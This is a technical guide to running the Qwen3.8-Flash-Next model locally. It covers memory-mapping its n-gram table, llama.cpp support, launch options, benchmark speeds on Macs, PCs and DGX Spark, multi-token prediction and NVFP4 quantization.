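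The page cache can also make a test misleading. A video that Bartlett checked claimed good speeds with the model running in a container (an isolated environment) limited to 32 GB of RAM. Bartlett argues that the limit applied to the program but not to the host's page cache. If the host had 64 GB, it could still have kept all the experts in RAM.

### An 85 GB file on a 64 GB MacBook

Atomic Chat used memory mapping to run its 84.9 GB version on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip and 64 GB of memory. The GPU held 45.8 GB (43,720 MiB) of weights. The other 39.1 GB was the n-gram table, which stayed on the SSD except for the pages cached in memory.

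This required putting the table in a separate file from any weights for the graphics chip. Publishers usually split a large GGUF into several parts. On a Mac, llama.cpp maps each part, and if a part contains any weights for the graphics chip, it passes the whole mapped region to Metal, Apple's graphics interface. If the table is in such a part, macOS has to hold it in memory as well, and the program fails with an out-of-memory error at the first token.

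Atomic Chat therefore put the table in its own part by splitting the file with a limit of 2 GB per part. The table is much larger than that but can't be divided, so it ended up alone in the second part. tarruda's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* goes further and stores the table as a separate file, which the user can load fully into RAM or read row by row from the SSD.

The user also has to set how much memory macOS lets the graphics chip use. Atomic Chat's command sets this limit to 57,344 MiB, or 60.1 GB. In its test, the weights, context cache and working buffers used 44,125 MiB. The cache accounted for 256 MiB, enough for only several thousand tokens, but 13 GiB remained free, about twice what the cache needs for the full 262,144 tokens.

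Atomic Chat recommends its more accurate 92.9 GB version even for 64 GB machines. That version keeps 54.5 GB of weights in memory, leaving 5.6 GB under the limit. This is enough for a context of 131,072 tokens but not for the full context length. Other applications, macOS and the cached parts of the table would have to share about 10 GB.

Atomic Chat says that the model reads about 2.7 KB from the table per token, and that this comes to about 3 MB per second at 36 tokens per second. The multiplication gives only 0.1 MB per second:

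2.7 KB × 36 = 97 KB per second

The higher figure probably reflects whole-page reads. Each token needs 16 rows scattered across the table, and the system has to read at least one full page for each row that is not in the cache. With 4 KiB pages, this comes to 2.4 MB per second, close to the stated 3 MB. With the Mac's 16 KiB pages, it would be up to 9.4 MB per second, less whatever the cache supplies. Sleeping Robots repeats the 3 MB figure without saying that it measured the traffic.

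All of these rates are tiny for an SSD. The delay on each read matters more than the volume of data, and Atomic Chat puts that delay at under 100 microseconds. Even if the program fetched all 16 rows one after another, the reads would take at most 1.6 of the 28 milliseconds available for each token.

### Why the experts can't simply stay on the SSD

In Atomic Chat's 84.9 GB version, the selected experts total roughly 0.8 GB per token, about 300,000 times as much as the model reads from the table. With the experts on the SSD, generating 36 tokens per second would require reading 28 GB per second, which no laptop drive can do. The program also can't fetch the experts far in advance, so it could have to wait for the drive 48 times per token.

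Caching reduces reads from the SSD because nearby tokens often use some of the same experts. Bartlett measured this on a PC with an RTX 3060 and 31 GB of usable RAM, which could not hold all 45.3 GiB of experts. Each token used about 900 MiB of expert data, but only 25–28 MiB came from the SSD, so roughly 97% was already in memory.

The missing 3% still kept the SSD busy for the entire run, and the PC generated fewer than nine tokens per second. Processing prompts was worse, because a long prompt uses nearly every expert. The PC read between 27 and 57 GB from the SSD for a prompt of 2,343 tokens. Repeating the prompt did not help, because the system had discarded the first layers from the cache by the time it reached the last ones.

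Some newer programs decide where to keep each expert instead of leaving that to the operating system. Strata keeps the most frequently used experts in graphics memory and the rest in RAM or on the SSD. Ziadé (2026) reports in *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM* that streaming experts directly from the SSD with Hugging Face's Transformers library came within 6% of Strata's generation speed. carloslfu's *slotstream* streams the experts of a 104 GB version on Macs with much less memory than that. Experts can therefore stay on an SSD if the software is designed for it, while the n-gram table needs little more than ordinary memory mapping.

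### Moving the table to the processor's memory

On a machine with separate graphics memory, the table can go in RAM instead of on the SSD. SGLang does this on servers, and LMSYS tested it on four Nvidia H200 data-center chips. With the full-precision table divided among the chips, each held 83.91 GiB of weights. Moving the table to the server's main memory reduced that to 60.45 GiB. The total saving across the four chips was 93.8 GiB, nearly the whole 95.4 GiB table.

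Throughput fell by only 0.07% on average across tests with one, two and four simultaneous requests. The change did not alter the outputs for four test prompts. SGLang used the freed space for the KV cache, whose capacity rose from 1.84 million to 3.28 million tokens.

The same division suits a home PC with a graphics card, and llama.cpp leaves the table in RAM by default. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026) found that forcing the 11.5 GB table of the successor model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, onto the graphics card made the model 60 times slower.

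Moving the table to "CPU memory" on a DGX Spark doesn't save any memory, because the processor and graphics chip share the same memory. Pocharlies makes this point about a vLLM option, and it also applies to Macs and Strix Halo. On Strix Halo, the move can still keep the graphics chip under its limit. But on all of these machines, the table has to stay on the SSD to free up memory.

How much memory this frees depends on the table's precision. halogen, a program written specifically for Strix Halo, has a 62.1 GiB main file and a separate 47.7 GiB table. At exactly 8 bits per value, the table takes up more than two fifths of the total.

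### What the machines cost

Prices for computers with this much memory rose sharply before the model came out. In the Hacker News discussion of August 25, 2026, one commenter put a 128 GB Strix Halo machine at $3,500 to $4,000 and blamed the cost of memory. Another gave the original list price as $1,400, and a third had paid $1,600 for a board. A fourth said a used RTX 3090 cost between $1,000 and $2,000. These figures come from individual commenters, not retailers.

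Whylucian's undated comparison in *hardware specs* lists Strix Halo at $2,000, a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB at $3,499, a DGX Spark at $4,000, and an RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB graphics card, at $8,200. The Strix Halo price is little more than half the price the commenter reported in August, so the other three prices may well be too low for a buyer today.

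## Which programs can run it, and what had to be written first

On the day of the release, the standard version of llama.cpp could not open a Flash-Next GGUF file because it lacked code for the model's new types of layer. A GGUF file contains a model's weights and settings, but the code for its calculations is part of the program, so developers had to write that code first.

### What the program has to know

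When llama.cpp opens a model file, it reads the architecture name, here `qwen4exp`, and looks for code that implements that architecture. If it finds none, it stops with an error. Myric, who published an uncompressed GGUF conversion, warned on its page, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-APEX-GGUF*, that standard builds would reject the file for this reason.

Developers had existing work to build on. LMSYS notes that Qwen's models from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 already combined Gated DeltaNet with attention layers, and llama.cpp could run those models.

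| Part of Flash-Next | What the program does for each token | In earlier Qwen models? |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Updates a state of fixed size | Yes |
| Experts | Selects ten of 512 in each layer | Yes |
| Qwen Sparse Attention | Scores blocks of earlier tokens and selects up to 512 of them | No |
| N-gram table | Hashes the last two and three tokens and fetches 16 rows | No |
| Gated Residual | Carries four branches from layer to layer | No |

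A mistake in this code does not always cause a crash. For example, the hash functions for the n-gram table use fixed 64-bit multipliers. With a wrong multiplier, the program would fetch 16 unrelated rows for every token and keep running, and the user would notice only that the answers were worse.

In *Qwen3.8 Flash Next (qwen4exp)*, Lynxpda offers developers a 135 MB test model with the same layer types and multipliers as the real model, but random weights. Its output is meaningless, but programmers can use it to check that cleaning up the code hasn't changed the results. It also loads in seconds, unlike the 111.3 GB file.

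### Pull request 27742

At the release, Unsloth linked to pull request 27742, a proposed change to llama.cpp that the project's maintainers would review before merging it into the main version. Unsloth appears to have written it, since an early edition of its guide described the pending changes as its own. According to Myric, a developer on Qwen's side had submitted a competing pull request, 27739, but closed it in favour of 27742.

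The request added support for text and images but not multi-token prediction (MTP). Myric's conversion has a main file and a separate 0.9 GB file for the image encoder, and neither contains the MTP layer. The conversion script dropped the layer without a warning, and the request had no code to run it. The rival request included both the conversion and the code to run MTP, so leaving it out here was a choice to finish text and images first.

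Support for sparse attention is less clear. The main file includes the indexer's weights, but the request added no new operations to ggml, the library that carries out llama.cpp's basic calculations, so any block selection in the first version had to combine general-purpose operations. That spared developers from writing new code for each type of chip but probably made block selection slower. Lynxpda's instructions for later builds include a test of an operation called TOPK_QSA, so someone seems to have added a dedicated operation since.

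The request also changed the quantizer, which, according to vumpt, now automatically uses other formats for matrices whose rows don't divide evenly into blocks of 256.

Reports conflict on when the maintainers merged this work. Daily News' *llama.cpp Merges Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Model* announced the merge on August 27, the day after the release, but Myric's page still called the request unmerged on September 1. Myric's text was probably out of date, since it dates from when only the 16-bit conversion was ready, and Myric expected the warning to apply only until the merge. Daily News' *llama.cpp Adds Fixes and Multi-Token Prediction Support for Qwen Models* also lists five merged follow-up fixes, which would make little sense unless the main version already supported the model. The best estimate is therefore August 26 or 27, although Daily News does not give the number of the merged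 request.

Support for MTP took longer. Daily News listed two further requests for it, 27836 and 27941, as still in progress when the five fixes had been added. Unsloth's guide sends llama.cpp users who want MTP to a modified version. Lynxpda says that builds from about b10600 can load the MTP layer from its own file, so a recent standard build may be enough.

### A first run with llama.cpp

Users first need a recent build of llama.cpp. In the first days, they had to download the code from pull request 27742 and compile it themselves. Now `brew install llama.cpp` on a Mac or `winget install llama.cpp` on Windows installs a ready-made version, and Linux users can download one from the project's release page. Compiling for an Nvidia card requires the option `-DGGML_CUDA=ON`. On Macs, graphics chip support is on by default.

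The next step is to choose a file that leaves room for the cache and other programs. One command then downloads it and starts the model:

`llama serve -hf unsloth/Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF:UD-IQ3_XXS -c 32768`

The text after `-hf` gives the publisher and repository, and the label after the colon selects the version. This one is 82.0 GB, for a machine with 96 GB of memory. The model only has to be downloaded once. `-c` sets the context length to 32,768 tokens, which keeps the KV cache to about 0.8 GB.

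Once the model has loaded, the user can chat with it in a browser. Coding agents can connect to the same server because it accepts requests in OpenAI's API format.

Hugging Face shows a ready-made command on each model page, but the command may select the wrong file. On Unsloth's page it selects the 111.3 GB version, which is too large for a 96 GB machine. On Myric's page it selects the 354 GB conversion, which Myric sees no reason to run.

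A PC with a separate graphics card needs two more options. `-ngl 99` assigns every layer to the card, and `-ncmoe` followed by a number keeps the experts of that many layers in RAM. Bartlett's RTX 3090 held the experts of 19 of the 48 layers, which corresponds to `-ncmoe 29`. Llama.cpp can try to fit a model to the available memory automatically, but this can fail with Flash-Next, so setting the context length and the split between the card and RAM by hand is safer.

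Sampling settings control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Qwen recommends different values depending on whether the model reasons before it answers, which Qwen calls thinking.

| Setting | Effect | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Lower values favour the most probable tokens | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Top-k | Considers only this many of the most probable tokens | 20 | 20 |
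| Top-p | Keeps the most probable tokens up to this total probability | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Min-p | Drops tokens far less probable than the leading one | 0 | 0 |
| Presence penalty | Makes tokens already in the text less likely | 0 | 1.5 |

For thinking, the options to add are `--temp 1.0 --top-k 20 --top-p 0.95 --min-p 0`. If the model repeats itself endlessly, Qwen suggests a presence penalty of up to 2, but warns that high values can make the model mix languages.

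The last choice is the reasoning effort, which Flash-Next sets to the highest level, `xhigh`, by default, so a new user may wait a long time for a simple answer. Adding `--chat-template-kwargs '{"reasoning_effort":"medium"}'` reduces it, and `low` reduces it further. The option changes the instructions that the program inserts around the user's text, so it needs no other file. However, Qwen warns that in long agent tasks, less reasoning can lead to more failed attempts and therefore more tokens overall.

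Flash-Next also keeps its reasoning from earlier turns. This fills the context faster, but the program can reuse more of its cache because the earlier text stays the same. Setting `preserve_thinking` to false keeps only the reasoning since the latest user message.

### Desktop applications and Apple's MLX

Unsloth Desktop is the simplest option for people who don't want to use a command line. It runs on macOS, Windows and Linux, sets the sampling values and turns MTP on by default. It also moves parts of the model to RAM if the graphics card has too little memory. Unsloth says in *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, its guide to that newer model, that the application keeps the n-gram table in RAM when there is room and otherwise leaves it on the SSD.

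LM Studio and Ollama, two other popular applications, use llama.cpp's engine (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*). They can run Flash-Next only if they include a new enough version of the engine. Hugging Face lists both on Unsloth's download page, but that isn't evidence that anyone has tried them with this model, because it also lists them for Lynxpda's random weights. Unsloth recommends only llama.cpp and its own application.

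TechNode lists Ollama among the programs that support Qwen4-35B-A3B, so Ollama's developers had added code for closely related layers by December. Ollama users would still have to test whether Flash-Next runs, because the two models have different architecture names.

MLX, Apple's software for running models on its chips, needs separate code and its own file format. The 6-bit version that RigBase lists on a 256 GB Mac ran in oMLX, a program based on MLX, so Mac owners have an alternative to GGUF. But support varies between MLX programs. For Qwen4-35B-A3B, Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) lists mlx-vlm, which handles images, as ready at launch, while the code for mlx-lm, which handles text, was still being merged into the official version.

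### The slowdown after 35,000 tokens

The most serious fault a user has described is a slowdown in long conversations. On the model's Hugging Face page, a user running a 1-bit file in the latest llama.cpp reported that generation fell from 20 tokens per second to 1 after about 35,000 tokens. The user had left the weights and the n-gram table memory-mapped, and saw no rise in bandwidth use when generation slowed. Nobody in the discussion found the cause.

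Lynxpda built the small test model partly to investigate slowdowns of this kind. The possible causes Lynxpda lists are the indexer, attention over the whole KV cache, and the step that undoes rejected MTP drafts. Attention over the whole cache would mean that llama.cpp reads every stored key and value, losing much of the benefit of sparse attention.

That alone cannot explain the user's figures. At 35,000 tokens the cache is about 0.9 GB, while the active weights in the smallest file are roughly 4 GB by the earlier estimate. Reading the whole cache for every token would lower the speed from 20 to about 16 tokens per second. A drop to 1 would need a larger cause, such as an operation that runs far more slowly on long texts, or so little memory that the system keeps rereading weights from the SSD. Rereading would normally cause heavy disk traffic, which doesn't fit the user's account if "bandwidth"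 meant the disk.

Users can check their machine with `llama-bench`, a speed test that comes with llama.cpp. The option `-d 2048,8192,32768,65536` measures speed with four amounts of text already in the context. A gradual decline is normal, but a collapse between two lengths would reproduce the fault. It would then make sense to update llama.cpp, switch off MTP and try a smaller file or a machine with more free memory. Daily News also advises frequent updates, but does not specify what the five merged fixes repaired, so it is unclear whether any of them solved this problem.

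### Whether the work carried over to Qwen4

Qwen released Flash-Next early so that developers could prepare for Qwen4. The release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first Qwen4 model with open weights, tested that plan in early December. It has the same main parts as Flash-Next but is smaller, with 40 layers instead of 48, 256 experts per layer instead of 512, and an n-gram table of 20 billion parameters instead of 51 billion. Both models repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one with sparse attention.

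Llama.cpp supported it on release day, according to Local Model Watch, which cites Hugging Face's launch post. MTP also worked from the start this time. The n-gram table has the same internal name, `per_layer_token_embd`, in both models' GGUF files. These facts make it very likely that developers reused the Flash-Next code, although none of the projects has said so outright.

The preview seems to have reduced the work needed to support the new model, but some remained. Qwen labels the new model `qwen4_moe` instead of `qwen4_exp`, so a program needs at least a new entry for it. Qwen also supplies a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the older style of chat template can produce different tokens. On December 6, PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026) reported that vLLM supported the model only in its development version and a special image, and that SGLang's support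 was still in an unmerged pull request.

Settings don't carry over exactly to Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has no `medium` effort level and defaults to `high`. Unsloth also found that turning reasoning off through the chat template option, with `reasoning_effort` set to `off`, makes the server return an error because llama.cpp still has thinking enabled. Starting the server with `--reasoning off` avoids the error.

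Flash-Next may also get some of the benefit. According to InsiderLLM, version 1.1.1 of llama.cpp by default reads any single block of weights larger than 4 GiB from disk on demand, including Qwen4's n-gram table. Flash-Next's table is at least 28.8 GB in the published files, so the same default should apply to it. The experts should still load normally, because the largest matrix block in a layer takes up only 1.7 GB even at 16 bits. If the rule works the same way for both models, owners of smaller machines no longer need a special option to keep the table on the SSD.

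## How fast it runs on Macs, PCs and graphics cards

Without multi-token prediction (MTP), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next generates about 11 tokens per second on a desktop processor, 20 on a Strix Halo machine, 26 to 36 on high-end Macs and 100 on a 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. MTP often increases these speeds by 50% or more. A task can take a long time even on a fast machine, because processing the prompt takes time and the model often reasons at length before answering.

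### The limit set by memory bandwidth

A machine's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, limits decode speed because each token requires reading the active weights again:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Six billion active parameters at 4.5 bits each take up 3.4 GB. Sleeping Robots gives a memory bandwidth of about 218 GB/s for a Strix Halo machine, and Apple lists 819 GB/s for the M3 Ultra. HelixML's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Eight GPUs* (2026) gives roughly 12.8 TB/s for eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, or 1.6 TB/s each. The table compares the speed limits these figures imply with the speeds that Sleeping Robots, Unsloth and RockTalk (in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MLX 4bit*) measured without MTP.

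| Machine | Bandwidth | Limit in tokens per second | Measured | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strix Halo | 218 GB/s | 65 | 22 | 34% |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 819 GB/s | 243 | 26 | 11% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1,600 GB/s | 474 | 100 | 21% |

The newer M5 Ultra has 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to a commenter in garo-pro's Hacker News thread who linked to Apple's announcement. That would limit it to about 356 tokens per second, but the M3 Ultra's result suggests that the real speed would be far lower.

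The 3.4 GB figure accounts for part of the gap. Publishers usually use about 8 bits per weight for the parts of the model involved in every token, so a typical GGUF file requires reading 4 to 5 GB per token. In *Run Qwen 3.8 Flash Next (Qwen 4) 180B on CPU Only*, a user's test on the model's Hugging Face page, those parts take up 3.6 GiB even in Unsloth's 1-bit file.

The rest of the gap comes from work other than reading weights. In Sleeping Robots' *Qwen 3.8 27B on Strix Halo*, the same type of machine generated 9.6 tokens per second with a 22 GB file of the 27B model. That model uses all its weights for every token, so the machine was reading about 211 GB/s, almost the full memory bandwidth. Flash-Next uses less than half the bandwidth. Each of its 48 layers runs many small calculations one after another, and the memory is probably idle for much of that time.

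New, unoptimized code may also be slowing Flash-Next down. oMLX's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-Text-mxfp4* lists 58.3 tokens per second on an M5 Max for an older Qwen model with 10 billion active parameters. By the formula, Flash-Next should be faster, but Atomic Chat measured 36 tokens per second on the same type of chip. Atomic Chat used different software and left the n-gram table on the SSD, so the comparison is rough.

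### Measured speeds

The next table lists single-user speeds. It adds M3 Ultra results from rapid-mlx's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next 4bit* and mlx-community's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-oQ8e-mtp*, Strix Halo results from drluoto in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MTP GGUF*, and RTX PRO 6000 results from primitive-ai's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4*. A dash means the tester gave no figure.

| Machine | File | Context in tokens | Prefill, tokens/s | Decode, tokens/s | Decode with MTP | Tester |
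|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor, 96 GB RAM | Unsloth 1-bit, 72.5 GB | – | – | 10.8 | – | Hugging Face user |
| Same desktop with an RTX 5090 | Unsloth 1-bit, 72.5 GB | – | – | 52.0 | – | Hugging Face user |
| Strix Halo, 128 GB | Atomic Chat, 92.9 GB | 3,400 | 432 | 19.8 | 38.5 | Sleeping Robots |
| Strix Halo, 128 GB | Atomic Chat, 92.9 GB | 26,000 | 292 | 15.5 | 15.0 | Sleeping Robots |
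| Strix Halo | Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS, 93.7 GB | 8,000 | – | 16.8 | 31.7 | drluoto |
| MacBook, M5 Max, 64 GB | Atomic Chat, 84.9 GB | up to 512 | 518 | 36.0 | – | Atomic Chat |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, 256 GB | rapid-mlx 4-bit, 105 GB | 32,732 | 176 | 19.7 | – | rapid-mlx |
| Mac, M3 Ultra, 512 GB | Unsloth UD-Q4_K_XL, 111.3 GB | short | – | 26.4 | 56–86 | RockTalk |
| Mac, M3 Ultra, 256 GB | 4-bit MLX version | 16,000 | 729 | – | 52.9 | mlx-community |
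| RTX PRO 6000 | – | – | – | 100 | 170 | Unsloth |
| RTX PRO 6000, table in RAM | primitive-ai mixed-precision version | – | – | 91.2 | 142.6 | primitive-ai |

The day before the release, some Hacker News commenters expected higher speeds, guessing 25 to 30 tokens per second for Strix Halo and 50 to 70 for an M5 Max.

Software can make a larger difference than hardware. On Strix Halo, Sleeping Robots found that llama.cpp dropped to 5–6 tokens per second once the context passed about 1,000 tokens. It had been built without hipCUB, an AMD library, so the step that selects blocks for sparse attention ran on the processor instead of the graphics chip. Installing the library and recompiling with `-DGGML_CUDA_USE_CUB=ON` restored the speed. The slowdown that another user reported after 35,000 tokens probably has a different cause, since it starts much later.

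The RTX 5090's speed also varies widely between programs. infosave's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next q4tp + q2tp* reports 6.6 tokens per second with a 77 GB file in a program called Cortiq, about an eighth of the speed in the table.

### Why long prompts take so long

Prefill speed depends mainly on computing power, because the program can read a weight once and use it for many tokens of the prompt. On Sleeping Robots' machine, a batch of 2,048 tokens takes nearly five seconds, while reading every weight outside the n-gram table would take a quarter of a second.

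The desktop test on Hugging Face shows the same difference. Decode stopped getting faster beyond 8 processor threads, presumably because the memory could not supply data any faster, while prefill kept improving up to 24 threads.

Slow prefill is a problem for coding agents, which send instructions, tool descriptions and source files before the model writes anything. In rapid-mlx's test on the M3 Ultra, a 32,732-token prompt took 186 seconds to process, and the 256-token answer took another 13. yobo2u processed a prompt of similar length in 3.4 seconds on four Nvidia A800 data-center chips.

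Much of the wait on the Mac seems to come from software. On an M3 Ultra with 256 GB and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, rapid-mlx measured 215 tokens per second and mlx-community measured 772.

A graphics card has a larger advantage over a Mac in prefill than in decode. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compares an M5 Max with an RTX PRO 6000, using another 122-billion-parameter model and a context of 32,000 tokens. The card was 2.4 times as fast at prefill and 1.7 times as fast at decode.

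The program can cache an agent's processed prompt, so that later requests require processing only the new text. On HelixML's server, sending a related request to the cards that already held its prompt cut the wait from 2.5 to 0.29 seconds.

### System memory compared with graphics memory

The model runs much more slowly from ordinary RAM than from graphics memory, although Unsloth's guide says that using RAM "may make relatively little difference". A desktop with two channels of DDR5-5600 memory reads about 90 GB/s, so its limit under the formula is 27 tokens per second, an eighteenth of the limit for an RTX PRO 6000. The measured gap is smaller but still large, at 10.8 tokens per second on the desktop processor and 100 on the card.

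The statement is closer to the truth for a PC that uses both RAM and graphics card memory. With the 1-bit file, generating each token requires reading about 3.9 GB of weights that every token uses and 0.8 GB from the selected experts. Reading all of it from RAM at 90 GB/s takes 52 milliseconds. Putting the 3.9 GB on a card with the RTX 5090's bandwidth of about 1,800 GB/s cuts this to about 11 milliseconds, even with all the experts in RAM. The formula predicts that adding the card makes decode 4.6 times as fast, and in the desktop test it was 4.8 times as fast.

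A 32 GB card with most of the model in RAM thus reached about half the speed that Unsloth reports for a card with three times the memory. Qwen's earlier 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model can also run quickly with little graphics memory. One Hacker News commenter reported 40 tokens per second from it on a PC with 8 GB of graphics memory and 192 GB of RAM.

The number of experts on the card needs careful tuning. At the best setting, the desktop generated 52.0 tokens per second. Moving one more layer's experts to the card reduced this to 3.7, without any error message. The card had probably run out of memory, so its driver moved some data into RAM.

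Smaller files increase speed only when the experts are the bottleneck. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Qwen 4 - Preview) vs 3.8 27B*, the same tester reports 43.7 tokens per second for a 2-bit version with the graphics card and 52.0 for the 1-bit version. On the processor alone, the two were almost equal, at 11.1 and 10.8, because most of the data read for each token is stored at the same precision in both files.

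### Multi-token prediction

In ordinary decode, each pass through the model produces one token, so four tokens take four passes, as vLLM (2026) explains. MTP can produce several tokens in one pass:

1. **Draft.** The MTP layer takes the main model's internal representation and the latest token, and predicts the next token. It repeats this to draft, for example, three tokens.
2. **Check.** The main model processes the three drafts together, like a very short prompt, and makes its own prediction at each position.
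3. **Accept or reject.** The program keeps the drafts up to the first one that differs from the main model's choice. It replaces that one with the main model's token and discards any that follow.

Suppose the model is writing a function that adds two numbers, and the MTP layer drafts "return", "a" and "-". The main model also predicts "return" and "a", but then predicts "+" instead of "-", so the program outputs three tokens, "return a +", from one pass of the main model. If all three drafts had matched, it would have output four, because that pass also predicts the token after the drafts.

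In principle, MTP doesn't change the output because the main model decides every token. This holds even when the program picks tokens at random from the model's probabilities, since it can draw the main model's token at each position and keep the draft only if the two match. RockTalk found identical text with and without MTP when the program always chose the most probable token. Faulty code can still change the output, and drluoto says earlier community versions produced corrupted text with prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens.

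If each drafted token has probability *a* of being right when the ones before it are right, drafting three produces an average of 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ tokens per pass, or 2.95 at 80% and 1.88 at 50%. Predictable text therefore benefits most. On the M3 Ultra, RockTalk measured 86 tokens per second for a repetitive table, with 99% of drafts accepted, and 56 for an essay, with 53% accepted.

Unsloth reports that MTP makes the model 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with smaller gains on machines with slow memory, because checking drafts requires reading more experts from memory. The model processes the last accepted token and three drafts together, and selects ten experts per layer for each. If the selections were independent, the four tokens would need about 39 different experts per layer instead of ten. At 4.5 bits per weight, the machine would have to read 7.2 GB per pass instead of 3.4 GB, or 2.1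 times as much.

On a machine limited only by memory bandwidth, 2.95 tokens per pass would then make decoding only 1.4 times as fast, before counting drafting time. At 1.88 tokens per pass, MTP would slow decoding. A machine with fast memory loses less time on the extra reading. Neighbouring tokens often share experts, so there is less extra reading than this estimate assumes.

Measurements on slower machines don't follow Unsloth's rule closely. On Strix Halo, drluoto's speed for new code rose from 16.8 to 31.7 tokens per second, making it 1.9 times as fast. Vontra's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next MLX oQ8 MTP* reports an increase from 19.5 to 35.7 on an M3 Mac Studio. Drluoto's setup also drafts by copying phrases from earlier in the text, which contributed to the Strix Halo speedup. Copying works especially well for rewriting an existing file, where the setup reached 47.1 tokens per second.

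Long contexts can cancel MTP's speed gain. In Sleeping Robots' *EngramHalo.cpp*, which tests a version of llama.cpp modified for Strix Halo, MTP raised the speed from 20.5 to 38.5 tokens per second at a context of 3,400 tokens but lowered it from 16.8 to 15.0 at 26,000. Sleeping Robots attributes the slowdown to fewer accepted drafts. But drluoto measured a gain of about 1.7 times at 24,000 tokens with another modified version.

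Leaving the n-gram table on the SSD can also cancel the speedup from MTP, because every drafted token needs its own lookup. primitive-ai measured 142.6 tokens per second with MTP and the full-precision table in RAM, but only about 80 with it on the SSD. A 32 GB version of the table, read through memory mapping, raised the speed to 129.6. Home users' compressed tables are closer to this size.

### Tokens per second and time per task

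The time a task takes depends on the number of tokens as well as the speed:

time = prompt tokens / prefill speed + output tokens / decode speed

At Sleeping Robots' long-context speeds without MTP, a Strix Halo machine would need 89 seconds to process a 26,000-token prompt and another 258 seconds to write 4,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning.

In a test summarized in Daily News' *Local Benchmark Comparison*, a user ran 8-bit versions of Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision on two linked Strix Halo machines. DeepSeek generated tokens about 40% more slowly but finished a coding task in 12 minutes at medium effort, while Flash-Next took 25. If generation took up most of the time, Flash-Next wrote about three and a half times as many tokens. At its highest effort setting, Flash-Next had not finished after three hours. One task is not enough to rank the models, but the result is a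 good reason to try a lower effort setting.

Sleeping Robots found that in long coding sessions the model sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer, so the agent repeated the request. The llama.cpp option `--reasoning-budget 8192` limits reasoning to 8,192 tokens, but generating that many still takes about seven minutes at 20 tokens per second.

With reasoning off, Flash-Next can also be slower than its smaller relative, Qwen3.8-27B. On the M3 Ultra, rapid-mlx ran the same test questions on 4-bit versions of both models, without MTP. Qwen3.8-27B finished in 44.5 minutes and Flash-Next in 68.5, with similar scores. On a short prompt, this software generated 40.3 tokens per second with the 27B model and 25.7 with Flash-Next, even though the 27B model has more active parameters and so has to read several times as much data per token.

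Compression may also affect how many tokens the model generates. Unsloth claims that version 3.1 of its method saves 50% of them. If that held for the Strix Halo example, the total time would fall from 347 to 218 seconds. MTP would save less time, even at Unsloth's maximum speedup of 1.7 times.

The 50% figure covers three models together, and the text of the announcement does not name the tasks or the competing files. The figure also seems high. Migdał measured about 25% extra tokens for a 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, and eliminating all of them would reduce token use by only 20%. Competing files of Flash-Next may waste more tokens than that, but users can compare total tokens and completion times on their own tasks before counting on a 50% saving.

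## Recipes for Nvidia's DGX Spark

Within two weeks of the release, owners of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small machine with 128 GB of unified memory, had published detailed recipes for running Flash-Next on it, including launch settings, memory budgets and accounts of what went wrong. They measured generation speeds of 17 to 46 tokens per second for a single user on one Spark, depending on how heavily the recipe compresses the model and whether it uses multi-token prediction (MTP). Most recipes start from a 135 GB version of the model, which is slightly too large for one Spark.

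### NVFP4 and the RadixArk checkpoint

NVFP4 is a 4-bit number format that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the Spark's GB10, can calculate with directly. It divides weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale. A 32-bit scale applies to the whole matrix. To recover a weight, the program multiplies three numbers:

w ≈ q × block scale × matrix scale

The 4-bit value q can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Including its share of the block scale, each weight takes 4.5 bits, the same as in llama.cpp's Q4_0.

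The uneven steps represent small weights more precisely than large ones. If the largest weight in a block is 0.048, the two scales multiply to 0.008, and a weight of 0.004 is stored exactly as 0.5 × 0.008. A weight of 0.040 would need the value 5, which the format lacks, so it becomes 0.032 or 0.048. Q4_0 has even steps of 0.006, so it would round these weights to 0.006 and 0.042.

NVFP4's small blocks also suit this model. The rows of 640 weights that don't fit llama.cpp's 256-weight blocks divide evenly into 40 blocks of 16, so NVFP4 can store all the experts' matrices.

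The best-known NVFP4 version comes from RadixArk, where the SGLang team works. RadixArk (2026) converted only the experts that the router selects, took the n-gram table from Qwen's FP8 release, and left everything else at 16 bits. The sizes below are calculated from the parameter counts.

| Part | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | NVFP4, 4.5 bits | 68 GB |
| N-gram table | FP8, 8 bits | 51 GB |
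| Everything else, including MTP | BF16, 16 bits | 16 GB |
| Total | | 135 GB |

Programs on a Spark can use about 131 GB (121.7 GiB), according to MagneticLab's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4*, the page for another compressed version. The RadixArk checkpoint is larger than that, even without the KV cache. Before the release, a user in Nvidia's forum thread on the model calculated that storing every weight at 4 bits would take only 82 GiB (88 GB), but warned that publishers often store such tables at higher precision. Nvidia's release announcement lists "DGX Spark clusters", not a single Spark, among the suitable local hardware.

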